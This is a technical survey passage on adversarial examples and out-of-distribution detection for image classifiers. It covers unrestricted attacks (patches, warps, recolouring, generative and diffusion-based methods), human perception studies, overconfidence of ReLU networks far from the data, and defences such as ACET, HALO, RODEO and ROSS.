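Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, built their definition from the set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that people can label and the label $c(x)$ that people give. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier *h* are then

$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : h(x) \ne c(x)\}.$$

This is the error-region condition, restricted to inputs that have a correct label. It excludes fooling images, which people cannot label, but includes both the results of successful norm-bounded attacks and the model's ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who exploits these mistakes by submitting unaltered test images until the model gets one wrong. Against a model with a 1% error rate, that takes about 100 tries on average.

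Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, use a narrower definition. The attacker starts with a picture *x* that the model labels correctly and turns it into *x′* by a transformation that no norm limit on pixel values describes. The result must meet three conditions:

- people's most common label is the same for *x* and *x′*;
- the model gives *x′* a different label;
- people find the altered pictures about as genuine as the originals, so that $|\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]| \le \Delta$.

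Here *R* is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, and Δ is a tolerance. The third condition compares averages over many images, so it can test an attack but not a single image. The table applies both definitions to four inputs that a model gets wrong.

| Input | Song and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 7, rotated by 30 degrees | Counts, since people still read a 7 | Counts only if the tilt looks natural |
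| A photograph of a sparrow, recoloured bright blue | Counts if people still call it a sparrow | Does not count if people notice the recolouring |
| A photograph of a banana with a garish patch pasted beside it | Counts | Does not count, since people notice the patch |
| A dachshund in a hot-dog costume, labelled "hot dog" | Counts | Does not count, since there is no original picture |

Small variations can change these verdicts. A 6 turned upside down is a 9. If the model still labels it "6", the image counts under the first definition, because people and the model disagree, but not under the second, because people's label has changed. Recolouring a bird keeps the correct label if the classes are "bird" and "ship", but may change it if the classes are species that people tell apart by colour. If someone photographs a printed patch next to a real banana, the picture is unedited, so people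 may well rate it as real.

The dachshund example comes from attacks on Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture contains a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter, where people with no apparent expertise had fooled the app with costumes, a granola bar and a traffic cone. Like the people who pirate boxing broadcasts, these attackers didn't need to avoid notice. The broader definition of adversarial examples, which doesn't require small perturbations, is therefore the better starting point for security.

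### Warps, colours and patches

Spatial attacks move pixels around instead of changing their brightness. The simplest try many rotations and shifts and keep one that fools the model. A more flexible kind gives each position (*i*, *j*) its own displacement *V*:

$$x'(i,j) = x\big((i,j) + V(i,j)\big).$$

The attacker uses the gradient to choose how far to displace each pixel, and smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used this method and also built attacks that add fog or snow. Their snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to cause the most errors. The optimised snow was lighter than random snow but exposed more errors.

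Colour attacks range from crude to elaborate. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the picture but not its brightness. cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour separate regions, and NCF picks colours found in real scenes. Other attacks change the texture of a surface.

A patch attack covers part of the scene and leaves the rest untouched. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues made a printable sticker that caused a classifier to label a banana "toaster" when the sticker lay beside it. They searched for a patch *q* that raised the model's confidence in a chosen class *k*, averaged over many photographs *x* and placements *t*:

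$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\log p_k(A(q, x, t))\big].$$

Here *A* pastes the patch into the photograph at a given position, size and angle. Because of the averaging, one patch can work in scenes the attacker has never seen. A patch that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 picture changes about 2,500 pixels, each by any amount. This change is far outside the usual l2 and l-infinity budgets, but the banana is still in plain view, so the correct label is still "banana".

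### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues made new pictures instead of altering old ones. They trained a generator *g*(*z*, *y*), which turns a list of random numbers *z* and a class *y* into an image of that class, and then searched for a *z* whose image the classifier under attack would mislabel. The on-manifold attack of Stutz and colleagues also searches a generator's settings, but it starts from those of a real image. Here the starting point $z^0$ is random. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

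1. the negative log of the attacked classifier's confidence in the chosen wrong label;
2. a penalty for moving *z* far from $z^0$, without which the search might always end at the same image;
3. the negative log of a second classifier's confidence in the intended class *y*.

The third term helps keep the image recognisable, provided that the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. But it cannot guarantee that the image shows what the attacker intended, so five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each image or answered that it showed no valid class, and the majority decided. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority's answer matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

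Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certificates guaranteeing that no attack within a perturbation budget of 0.1 could raise the first's error rate above 35.0% or the second's above 5.8%. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 images per digit that it mislabelled. People gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The certificates remained valid because they cover only small changes to existing images. Since the sample contained only images that the classifiers had mislabelled, the 86.6% and 88.8% figures measure the share of apparent mistakes that were real, not the classifiers' error rates.

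The second set of targets had gone through adversarial training. The table gives the success rates of PGD within a norm limit and of generated images without added noise.

| Data | PGD | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (the network of Mądry and colleagues) | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, faces labelled male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

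The two columns are not directly comparable. PGD started from given test images, and any wrong label counted as a success, while the generator could start anywhere but had to produce a particular wrong label. The PGD column mainly measures how well each network resisted the attacks it was trained against.

A second network with the same architecture and ordinary training correctly labelled 95.1% of the generated digits that had fooled the MNIST network. So the search had found mistakes specific to one network, not digits that were simply hard to read. When the attack could also add pixel noise of up to 0.3, the second network's accuracy fell to 78.3%.

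When Song and colleagues raised PGD's budget to 0.31 against the first certified classifier, it succeeded about as often as their own attack, but the resulting digits looked less natural. People shown a PGD digit beside a real one picked out the PGD digit 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the digits generated by Song and colleagues' attack. Guessing would give 50%, so people could usually identify the generated digits too.

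### Diffusion models

Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which can handle detailed photographs. A typical attack converts a photograph into a compressed code, adds noise to the code, and removes the noise in steps while steering the result towards an error. *ScoreAdv* (2025) steers with the gradient of the model under attack. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute model's gradient and relies on the resulting pictures also fooling the target. Computing a gradient through many denoising steps normally requires storing every intermediate result. *IDATA* recomputes them when needed, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

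The attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires only the confidences that the target model returns, not its gradients.

1. Run the photograph's code backwards through the last five of 20 denoising steps, which makes it noisy.
2. Try small changes to the code, decode each version into a picture, submit it to the target, and use the answers to move the code towards the strongest wrong class.
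3. Remove noise for one step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture is finished.

With at most 720 queries per image, this attack lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet models from 89.4% to 12.1%. On four adversarially trained models, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 9.6%, and to 5.5% when the attack also steered the denoising towards the runner-up class. But steering can add visible features of that class, so the original label may no longer be correct. The four defended models date from around 2017 and were trained on single-step attacks, so these results are weak evidence about the current leaders on RobustBench.

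### How much norm-bounded robustness carries over

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was the leading defence in 2018, and nobody had broken it within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it without that limit. Their attack could change only pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel, which left the digit intact, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Training with a larger perturbation budget would not have helped, because a norm ball big enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

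The second attack needed no knowledge of the network. It drew a line across the digit at a random angle, checked the network's answer, and tried again if the answer was right. It found an error after a median of six queries.

Kang and colleagues measured the effect on photographs, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. They trained models against one kind of attack and tested them on six others: l1 changes, warping, fog, snow, a striped noise called Gabor noise, and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. Attacks of different kinds have no common unit of size, so the score for an attack *A* compares the model *M* with the best models trained against *A* itself, over six sizes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$:

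$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, \text{best model trained against } A)}.$$

A score of 100 means that the model does as well as it would if its designers had known the attack in advance. The table shows how the scores change with the l-infinity budget used in training.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against l-infinity attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
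|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on l-infinity changes with a budget of 4/255 triples the model's average score against the other attacks, so some robustness carries over. Raising the budget beyond 8/255 makes the model more robust to l-infinity attacks but less robust to the rest. Training on l2 changes works better and reaches an average score of 50.7, about half of what training against each attack would achieve.

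### Asking people

Most papers on unrestricted attacks claim that their pictures look natural, but many rely on automatic measures of quality, and those that asked people used studies too weak to show whether the claim is true. Fazlija and colleagues tested it with a larger set of controls. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they could tell edited pictures from unedited ones. Each then rated 50 real photographs, 50 attacked ones and six attention-check pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Of the 599 people invited, 346 completed the study and passed the checks, with at least 50 for each of six attacks.

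Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether real and attacked pictures look alike. They started by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2, then tested whether the data ruled this out. Failing to find a difference in an ordinary test would not show that the pictures look alike, because the study might be too small to detect one.

The target was an ImageNet model trained at 4/255. The success rate in the table is the share of 2,966 photographs for which the attack fooled the model.

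| Attack | Method | Success rate | Attacked pictures, average rating | Real pictures, average rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

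All six well-known attacks failed the test by a wide margin, so by the paper's definition none of them produced unrestricted adversarial examples against this model. The least noticeable attack was also the least successful, and the most noticeable was the most successful. The attacks might have needed smaller changes against a less robust model. The participants were also looking for signs of editing, which most viewers don't do.

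The ratings measure whether people notice a manipulation, not whether they would still give the picture its original label. Someone might notice that a picture was doctored and still clearly see a lizard in it, or think it is genuine but see something else. ACA's pictures often resembled the originals only vaguely, so it is especially unclear whether people would still give them their original labels.

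Automatic measures were a poor substitute for the participants' judgments. A ranking that combined eight of them put NCF first, although people found its pictures the least convincing. One of the eight, the Fréchet distance, compares the statistics of two sets of images, and its score was best for NCF and worst for AdvPP. Sample size may explain part of that result, because the distance tends to be larger for small sets, and AdvPP had fooled the model on only about 240 pictures, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the 2026 diffusion attack, because the main evidence that its pictures look natural is a closely related measure. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was a better judge and flagged about 90% of the pictures from four of the attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

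*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which people helped score the attacks. About a hundred teams entered, and the finalists' programs attacked 5,000 unseen photographs. For every picture that fooled the model, five people judged whether it still showed the same thing and rated its quality. A picture scored nothing if the majority thought its content had changed, and otherwise up to one point for quality. The winning team scored 2,210 out of 5,000.

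A program scored the earlier rounds, and the organisers included similarity to the original in the score. They explained that teams could otherwise have submitted unrelated pictures from the internet that the model happened to misclassify. Such pictures are unrestricted adversarial examples as Song and colleagues define them, but the organisers considered them meaningless for the contest.

The rules set no norm limit, but the teams in first, fourth and fifth place all used l-infinity perturbations. The winners tried bounds from 4/255 to 64/255 on each picture and kept the smallest that fooled a set of test models. Small changes made sense because the judges rewarded pictures that looked like the originals. The targets named for the first two rounds were ordinary networks with some blurring and padding added, so attackers had little need for more elaborate attacks. The results therefore reflect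 the contest's scoring more than they show which attacks work best against a defended model.

### Training against wider sets

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed defending against every change that people cannot see, which they call the perceptual threat model. It is narrower than the unrestricted one, since it excludes visible patches. Nobody can compute exactly what people can see, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal signals:

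$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2,$$

where φ(*x*) lists the normalised signals that *x* produces in each layer. Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of a norm, so each step looks for the worst image $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$.

To check the distance, they showed people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people answered "different". Automatic measures did much worse in SCOOTER, where even the best measure of similarity to the original rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings. The two results aren't directly comparable, because SCOOTER's figure is for individual pictures rather than averages, and its participants judged whether a single picture looked edited without seeing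 the original. A distance can predict well whether people see a difference between two pictures and still be a poor predictor of whether they find a single picture suspicious.

The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column gives accuracy when the attacker may use whichever of the five attacks works on a given image.

| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the five |
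|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| l2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks. The resulting model was slightly worse than the l2-trained model against norm-bounded attacks and much better against warping and recolouring. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained model scored 27.8% against any of four attacks, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on all four, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

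Another approach is to learn the permitted set from examples. In 2020 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained a generator *G* on pairs of related pictures, such as one scene under two kinds of lighting, and defined the permitted set for a picture *x* as

$$\{G(x, z) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon\}.$$

The budget limits the generator's settings *z*, so the pixels may change a lot as long as the change resembles those in the generator's training pairs. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing can then work on *z* instead of the pixels. Robey's training against learned models of natural variation is similar. The protection is limited by the generator's quality and covers only the kinds of change in its training pairs.

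All these methods replace one permitted set with a larger one, and an attacker can step outside the new set too. A visible patch is outside the perceptual set, and a generator trained on changes of lighting won't produce a dachshund in a costume. A perfect set is out of reach because describing it exactly would be as hard as labelling every image correctly.

But some sets are much better than others. Perceptual training raised accuracy from 12.3% to 32.5% against five attacks that it had not trained on, which it would not have done if it had only exchanged one arbitrary set for another. A more serious problem is that the method defends poorly within its own set. An attack that Laidlaw and colleagues built, limited by the LPIPS distance, reduced the model in the table to 2.4% accuracy and their best CIFAR-10 model to 9.8%.

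## Inputs with no correct label: why networks are confident far from the data

Every class a network can choose is wrong when the input is an image of random static, or when a CIFAR-10 model, whose ten classes include no apes, gets a photograph of a chimpanzee. Training the model to choose better cannot help with these inputs, but its confidence can still be wrong. An even split of 10% per class would do little harm, because the system could reject any input whose highest confidence falls below a threshold, but an input classified with 99% confidence would pass.

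### Evolving images that fool a network

Nguyen and colleagues found their fooling images mainly with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's confidences, not its gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, mutates it at random and runs the network on the result. The mutant replaces the current best image for any class in which the network gives it a higher confidence.

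They encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately and starts from random static. The indirect encoding stores a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, so one mutation can change the whole picture, and the images tend to have symmetry and repeated patterns. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped theirs would be recognisable too.

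On MNIST, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images for every digit class that looked nothing like digits but were classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The patterned images reached that confidence after a few generations. ImageNet was harder, and the directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same confidence as for natural photographs.

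The patterned images also suggest that the network adds up evidence from local features, whether or not those features form an object. The image labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one labelled "starfish" has orange on blue. Many of the images repeat one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. To be labelled a baseball, an image needs only the features that distinguish baseballs from the other classes on the list.

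Using several networks at once did not prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of three networks with different architectures, and an evolutionary algorithm still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

One possible defence is to add a class for fooling images and retrain the network. This did not help on MNIST. After 15 rounds of evolving new images and adding them to the training set, the extra class made up a quarter of the data, and evolution still produced fooling images with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the results differed because patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. But the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class. It had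 apparently learned the style of the image generator, which would give little protection against meaningless images made in other ways.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the regions a network assigns to its classes are far larger than the areas that real images occupy, so an image can lie deep inside a class's region and still be far from any training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of this idea for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, including most convolutional ones. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and within each piece every class score is a linear function of the input.

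1. Take almost any input *x* and move away from the origin along the ray α*x*, with α increasing.
2. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the score of class *k* is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
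4. The softmax function turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1:

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-[\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x + a_k - a_j]}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1.$$

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same slope $v_k$ in any region, and this assumption almost always holds in a trained network. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest rise.

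Suppose two classes start with equal scores, and one gains 0.5 on the other for each unit of distance. At distance *t*, the softmax confidence in the higher-scoring class is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5t})$, which is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, the confidence still reaches 0.993, but at a distance of 100 instead of 10.

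Some classifiers behave in the opposite way. A radial-basis network gives each class a score made of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|_2^2}.$$

Every bump fades with distance, so far from the data all the scores approach zero, the classes tie, and each confidence approaches 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues proved that every confidence is within *e* of 1/*K* once the distance *r* to the nearest training point satisfies

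$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + Ke)}\right),$$

where *A* is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and *A* = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every confidence between 9% and 11%. High confidence far from the data is therefore not a necessary feature of classifiers, but radial-basis networks rely on raw pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

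The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values are limited. No CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm above 55.4, and the theorem does not establish whether confidence gets close to 1 within that distance of the origin. To test this, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then clipped the values back to the valid range, which at that factor sets about 88% of them to the maximum. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images, so the problem also occurs among valid images.

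### Training for uncertainty on noise

Because noise has no correct label, Hein and colleagues trained the network to split its confidence evenly among the classes when given noise. Half of each training batch was labelled images and half was noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The network learned to assign no class high confidence on the noise.

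This left pockets of high confidence close to the noise images, so they added an attack. Adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, searches around each noise image *z* for the point where the network is most confident, and trains on that point:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\right].$$

The inner search is PGD with 40 steps. It resembles ordinary adversarial training, but the ball surrounds noise instead of a photograph. The budget can be 0.3, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, because noise has no correct label for the change to alter and the ball almost never contains a real picture. The table shows the average highest confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks.

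| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise under attack, budget 0.3 | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs under attack, budget 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on noise alone removed the overconfidence on noise and much of the overconfidence on house numbers, but an attacker could restore nearly full confidence by altering the noise. ACET withstood a 200-step attack, five times as long as the one used in training, and its test error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (8.44% against 8.87%). It also lowered confidence on attacked photographs, although none were used in training. However, ranking images by confidence distinguished attacked CIFAR-10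 photographs from normal ones only about as well as guessing.

The CIFAR-100 row shows ACET's main weakness, which is that it had no effect on photographs of objects outside the ten classes. Noise is so unlike a photograph that a network can learn to give low confidence on noise without lowering its confidence on photographs. The theorem also applies to ACET. On CIFAR-10, multiplying noise by a median factor of 45.3 still produced 99.9% confidence. On SVHN, half of the clipped images got more than 95% confidence.

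### Certified low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the formula for confidence itself. Their method estimates two densities: $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, how common images like *x* are in the training data, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, how common they are in a broad collection of other images. If $s_y(x)$ is the network's own confidence in class *y*, the corrected confidence is

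$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, s_y(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 1 and the network is 99% confident. If the outside density is 99 times the inside density, the corrected confidence is 10.9%. The correction never changes which class has the highest confidence, so it does not affect accuracy.

Each density is a sum of Gaussian bumps, and the outside bumps are always wider. The outside density therefore dominates far from the data, and the confidence provably approaches 1/*K* there, whatever the network computes. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that generative models, which estimate how likely an image is, could be used to detect fooling images. Meinke and Hein avoided modern generative models because these can assign high likelihood to images far from their training data. Gaussian bumps describe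 photographs less well, but their behaviour far from the data is easy to control.

The formula also bounds confidence throughout a ball around any input. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise, found the largest ball around each in which their own model could not exceed 11% confidence, and attacked other detectors inside those balls. An attack succeeded if the altered noise scored as more normal than the median real photograph. For CIFAR-10, attacks on eight of nine detectors succeeded for at least 90.5% of the images. Attacks on the ninth, ACET, never succeeded for CIFAR-10, but they did for 3.0% of the images on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein's own model was guaranteed to win because they chose the balls using its bound, but that does not explain why the other detectors did so badly.

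Researchers usually score outlier detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random normal image ranks as more normal than a random outlier. Perfect detection scores 100% and guessing scores 50%, while a score near 0% means that outliers almost always rank as more normal. Outlier exposure, a popular method, trains a network to assign equal probability to every class on a large collection of unrelated photographs. In Meinke and Hein's tests, it scored 98.8% on random noise but 0.0% when an attacker slightly perturbed the same kind of noise.

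The certificates of Meinke and Hein say little about outliers that resemble the training data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, covered some of these with interval bound propagation. The usual use of this technique is to prove that the correct class stays ahead throughout a ball. Here it bounds how far any class can get ahead of any other. If no lead can exceed *u*, the highest confidence is at most

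$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-u}}.$$

With ten classes and *u* = 0.97, that is 22.7%, the guarantee they obtained for a photograph of a chimpanzee under all l-infinity changes of up to 0.01.

Certifying labels usually reduces accuracy a lot, but this method barely reduced it, even on CIFAR-10, because the tight bounds apply only to outliers, where the ideal output is nearly constant. The training outliers came from a collection of 50 million small photographs, some of which showed CIFAR-10 objects. Requiring guaranteed low confidence on all of them lowered the model's confidence on real test images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues enforced the guarantee only on the easiest part of each batch, which was 80% of it for the model that handled the chimpanzee. The guarantees extended to kinds of outlier absent from training, and a digit classifier trained without any letters separated letters from digits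 better than earlier methods did. But the certified radius on CIFAR-10 is less than a third of the usual 8/255.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, also added an extra class. They designed its score to overtake all the others as an input moves away from the training data, rather than relying on examples to teach the class. This design provably stops the original classes from reaching arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. It uses the same growth of scores with distance that causes the problem in the theorem.

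### Small perturbations against the detector

A detector is itself a classifier with two classes, "normal" and "outlier", so a small perturbation can push an input across its decision boundary. An attacker can alter an outlier so that it passes as normal, or a normal photograph so that the system rejects it. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) asked in *HALO* whether adversarial training of the classifier prevents either attack.

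The first experiment used a two-dimensional problem with two square classes and two squares of outliers, spaced far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist. All the networks learned to be unsure about the outliers. One also had adversarial training on the two classes, and it correctly labelled every permitted alteration of a normal point. But it could still assign more than 90% confidence to points near the outlier squares, which then passed as normal. A network with adversarial training only on the outliers resisted attacks on outliers but not on normal points. Only the network trained on both kinds of attack withstood both.

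Networks can be confident near outliers because classifier training is only designed to keep the predicted label correct, and only near normal data. A dog photograph also counts as a success in training if "dog" wins with 60% confidence, though a detector with a threshold of 90% would reject it.

The proposed method, HALO, trains on both normal images and outliers. For normal images, it uses the TRADES loss plus a term that penalizes robustness well beyond the budget. For outliers, it pushes the output towards an even split across the classes and keeps it similar for an image and its attacked copy. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, averaged over six outlier sets: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, MNIST, textures and photographs of places.

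| Method | Attacks used in training | No attack | Outliers attacked | Normal images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | On outliers | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | On normal images | 72.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | On both | 76.5% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 35.9% |
| HALO | On both | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 61.8% |

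These results are less clear-cut than the two-dimensional example. TRADES, a defence for classifiers, gave the detector some robustness and did better under attack than ALOE, which trained on both kinds of attack. But TRADES detected unaltered outliers poorly and did worse than guessing when the attacker altered both kinds of image. One likely reason is that robust networks are not very confident even on photographs they label correctly, so their confidence differs less between normal images and outliers.

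Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) found a much worse failure in *RODEO*. Their CIFAR-10 detector, trained adversarially but without outliers, scored 80.5% without an attack and 18.9% under a 1,000-step PGD attack on both kinds of image. The two papers used different outliers and training, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but in both, defending the classifier did not adequately protect the detector.

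### Which outliers to train on

Nobody can train on every possible outlier, so the choice of examples matters. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that the training outliers should be varied and close to the normal data. Suppose that normal images cluster around 0 on a line and the training outliers around 10. The best boundary is at 5, so an outlier at 4 passes as normal even without an attack. If the training outliers were around 6, the boundary would be at 3.

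RODEO makes such outliers from the normal images themselves:

1. Take the name of a normal class, such as "screw", and find similar words, such as "nail", or a defect, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a photograph of a screw, then remove it with a diffusion model that steers the picture towards the new description.
3. Discard any result that still looks too much like the original class.
4. Use the remaining pictures as an extra class in adversarial training.

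In one test, a single class of a dataset counted as normal and the rest as outliers. The table compares three sources of training outliers.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | Average of six datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 69.3% | 36.5% |
| Generated by RODEO | 87.4% | 70.2% | 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the generated outliers were barely better than ordinary photographs. They helped far more on datasets that look nothing like ImageNet, such as brain scans and handwritten digits. On MNIST, the score under attack rose from 42.8% to 94.6%. The poor result for Gaussian noise fits with ACET's failure on CIFAR-100. RODEO scored only 14.9% under attack on photographs of industrial parts. Still, the best detectors without adversarial training did far worse on CIFAR-10, where one fell from 99.6%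 to 0.3%.

### Detection by smoothing

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so other methods add a detector to a finished network. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observed in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a small perturbation lowers a network's confidence more on outliers than on normal images. Their method, PRO, perturbs each input to lower the confidence as far as it can, and uses the lowest value as the score. On images that no attacker had altered, PRO worked better with an adversarially trained classifier. Its best version had an average AUROC of 95.0% on such a CIFAR-10 network and 91.8% on an ordinary one. Several other detectors got worse on the robust network, so adversarial training does not reliably improve detection even without an attacker.

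PRO is predictably weak against an attacker who pushes the score the other way. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked it on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks by raising the scores of outliers. At 8/255, the version of PRO that had done best in earlier tests fell to 10.5%.

Their own method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of the input, computes a detection score for each, and takes the median. It also measures how much the scores vary, because they tend to vary more for outliers. An input gets a bonus for stable scores only if its median is high, since some nonsense inputs have stable but low scores. Under attacks at 8/255, the best version of ROSS scored about 59% on CIFAR-10. HALO scored nearly 80% on the same six sets of outliers, but it requires training the network. On CIFAR-100, the best ROSS scores were below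 45%, which is worse than guessing, though the detectors without ROSS scored far lower.

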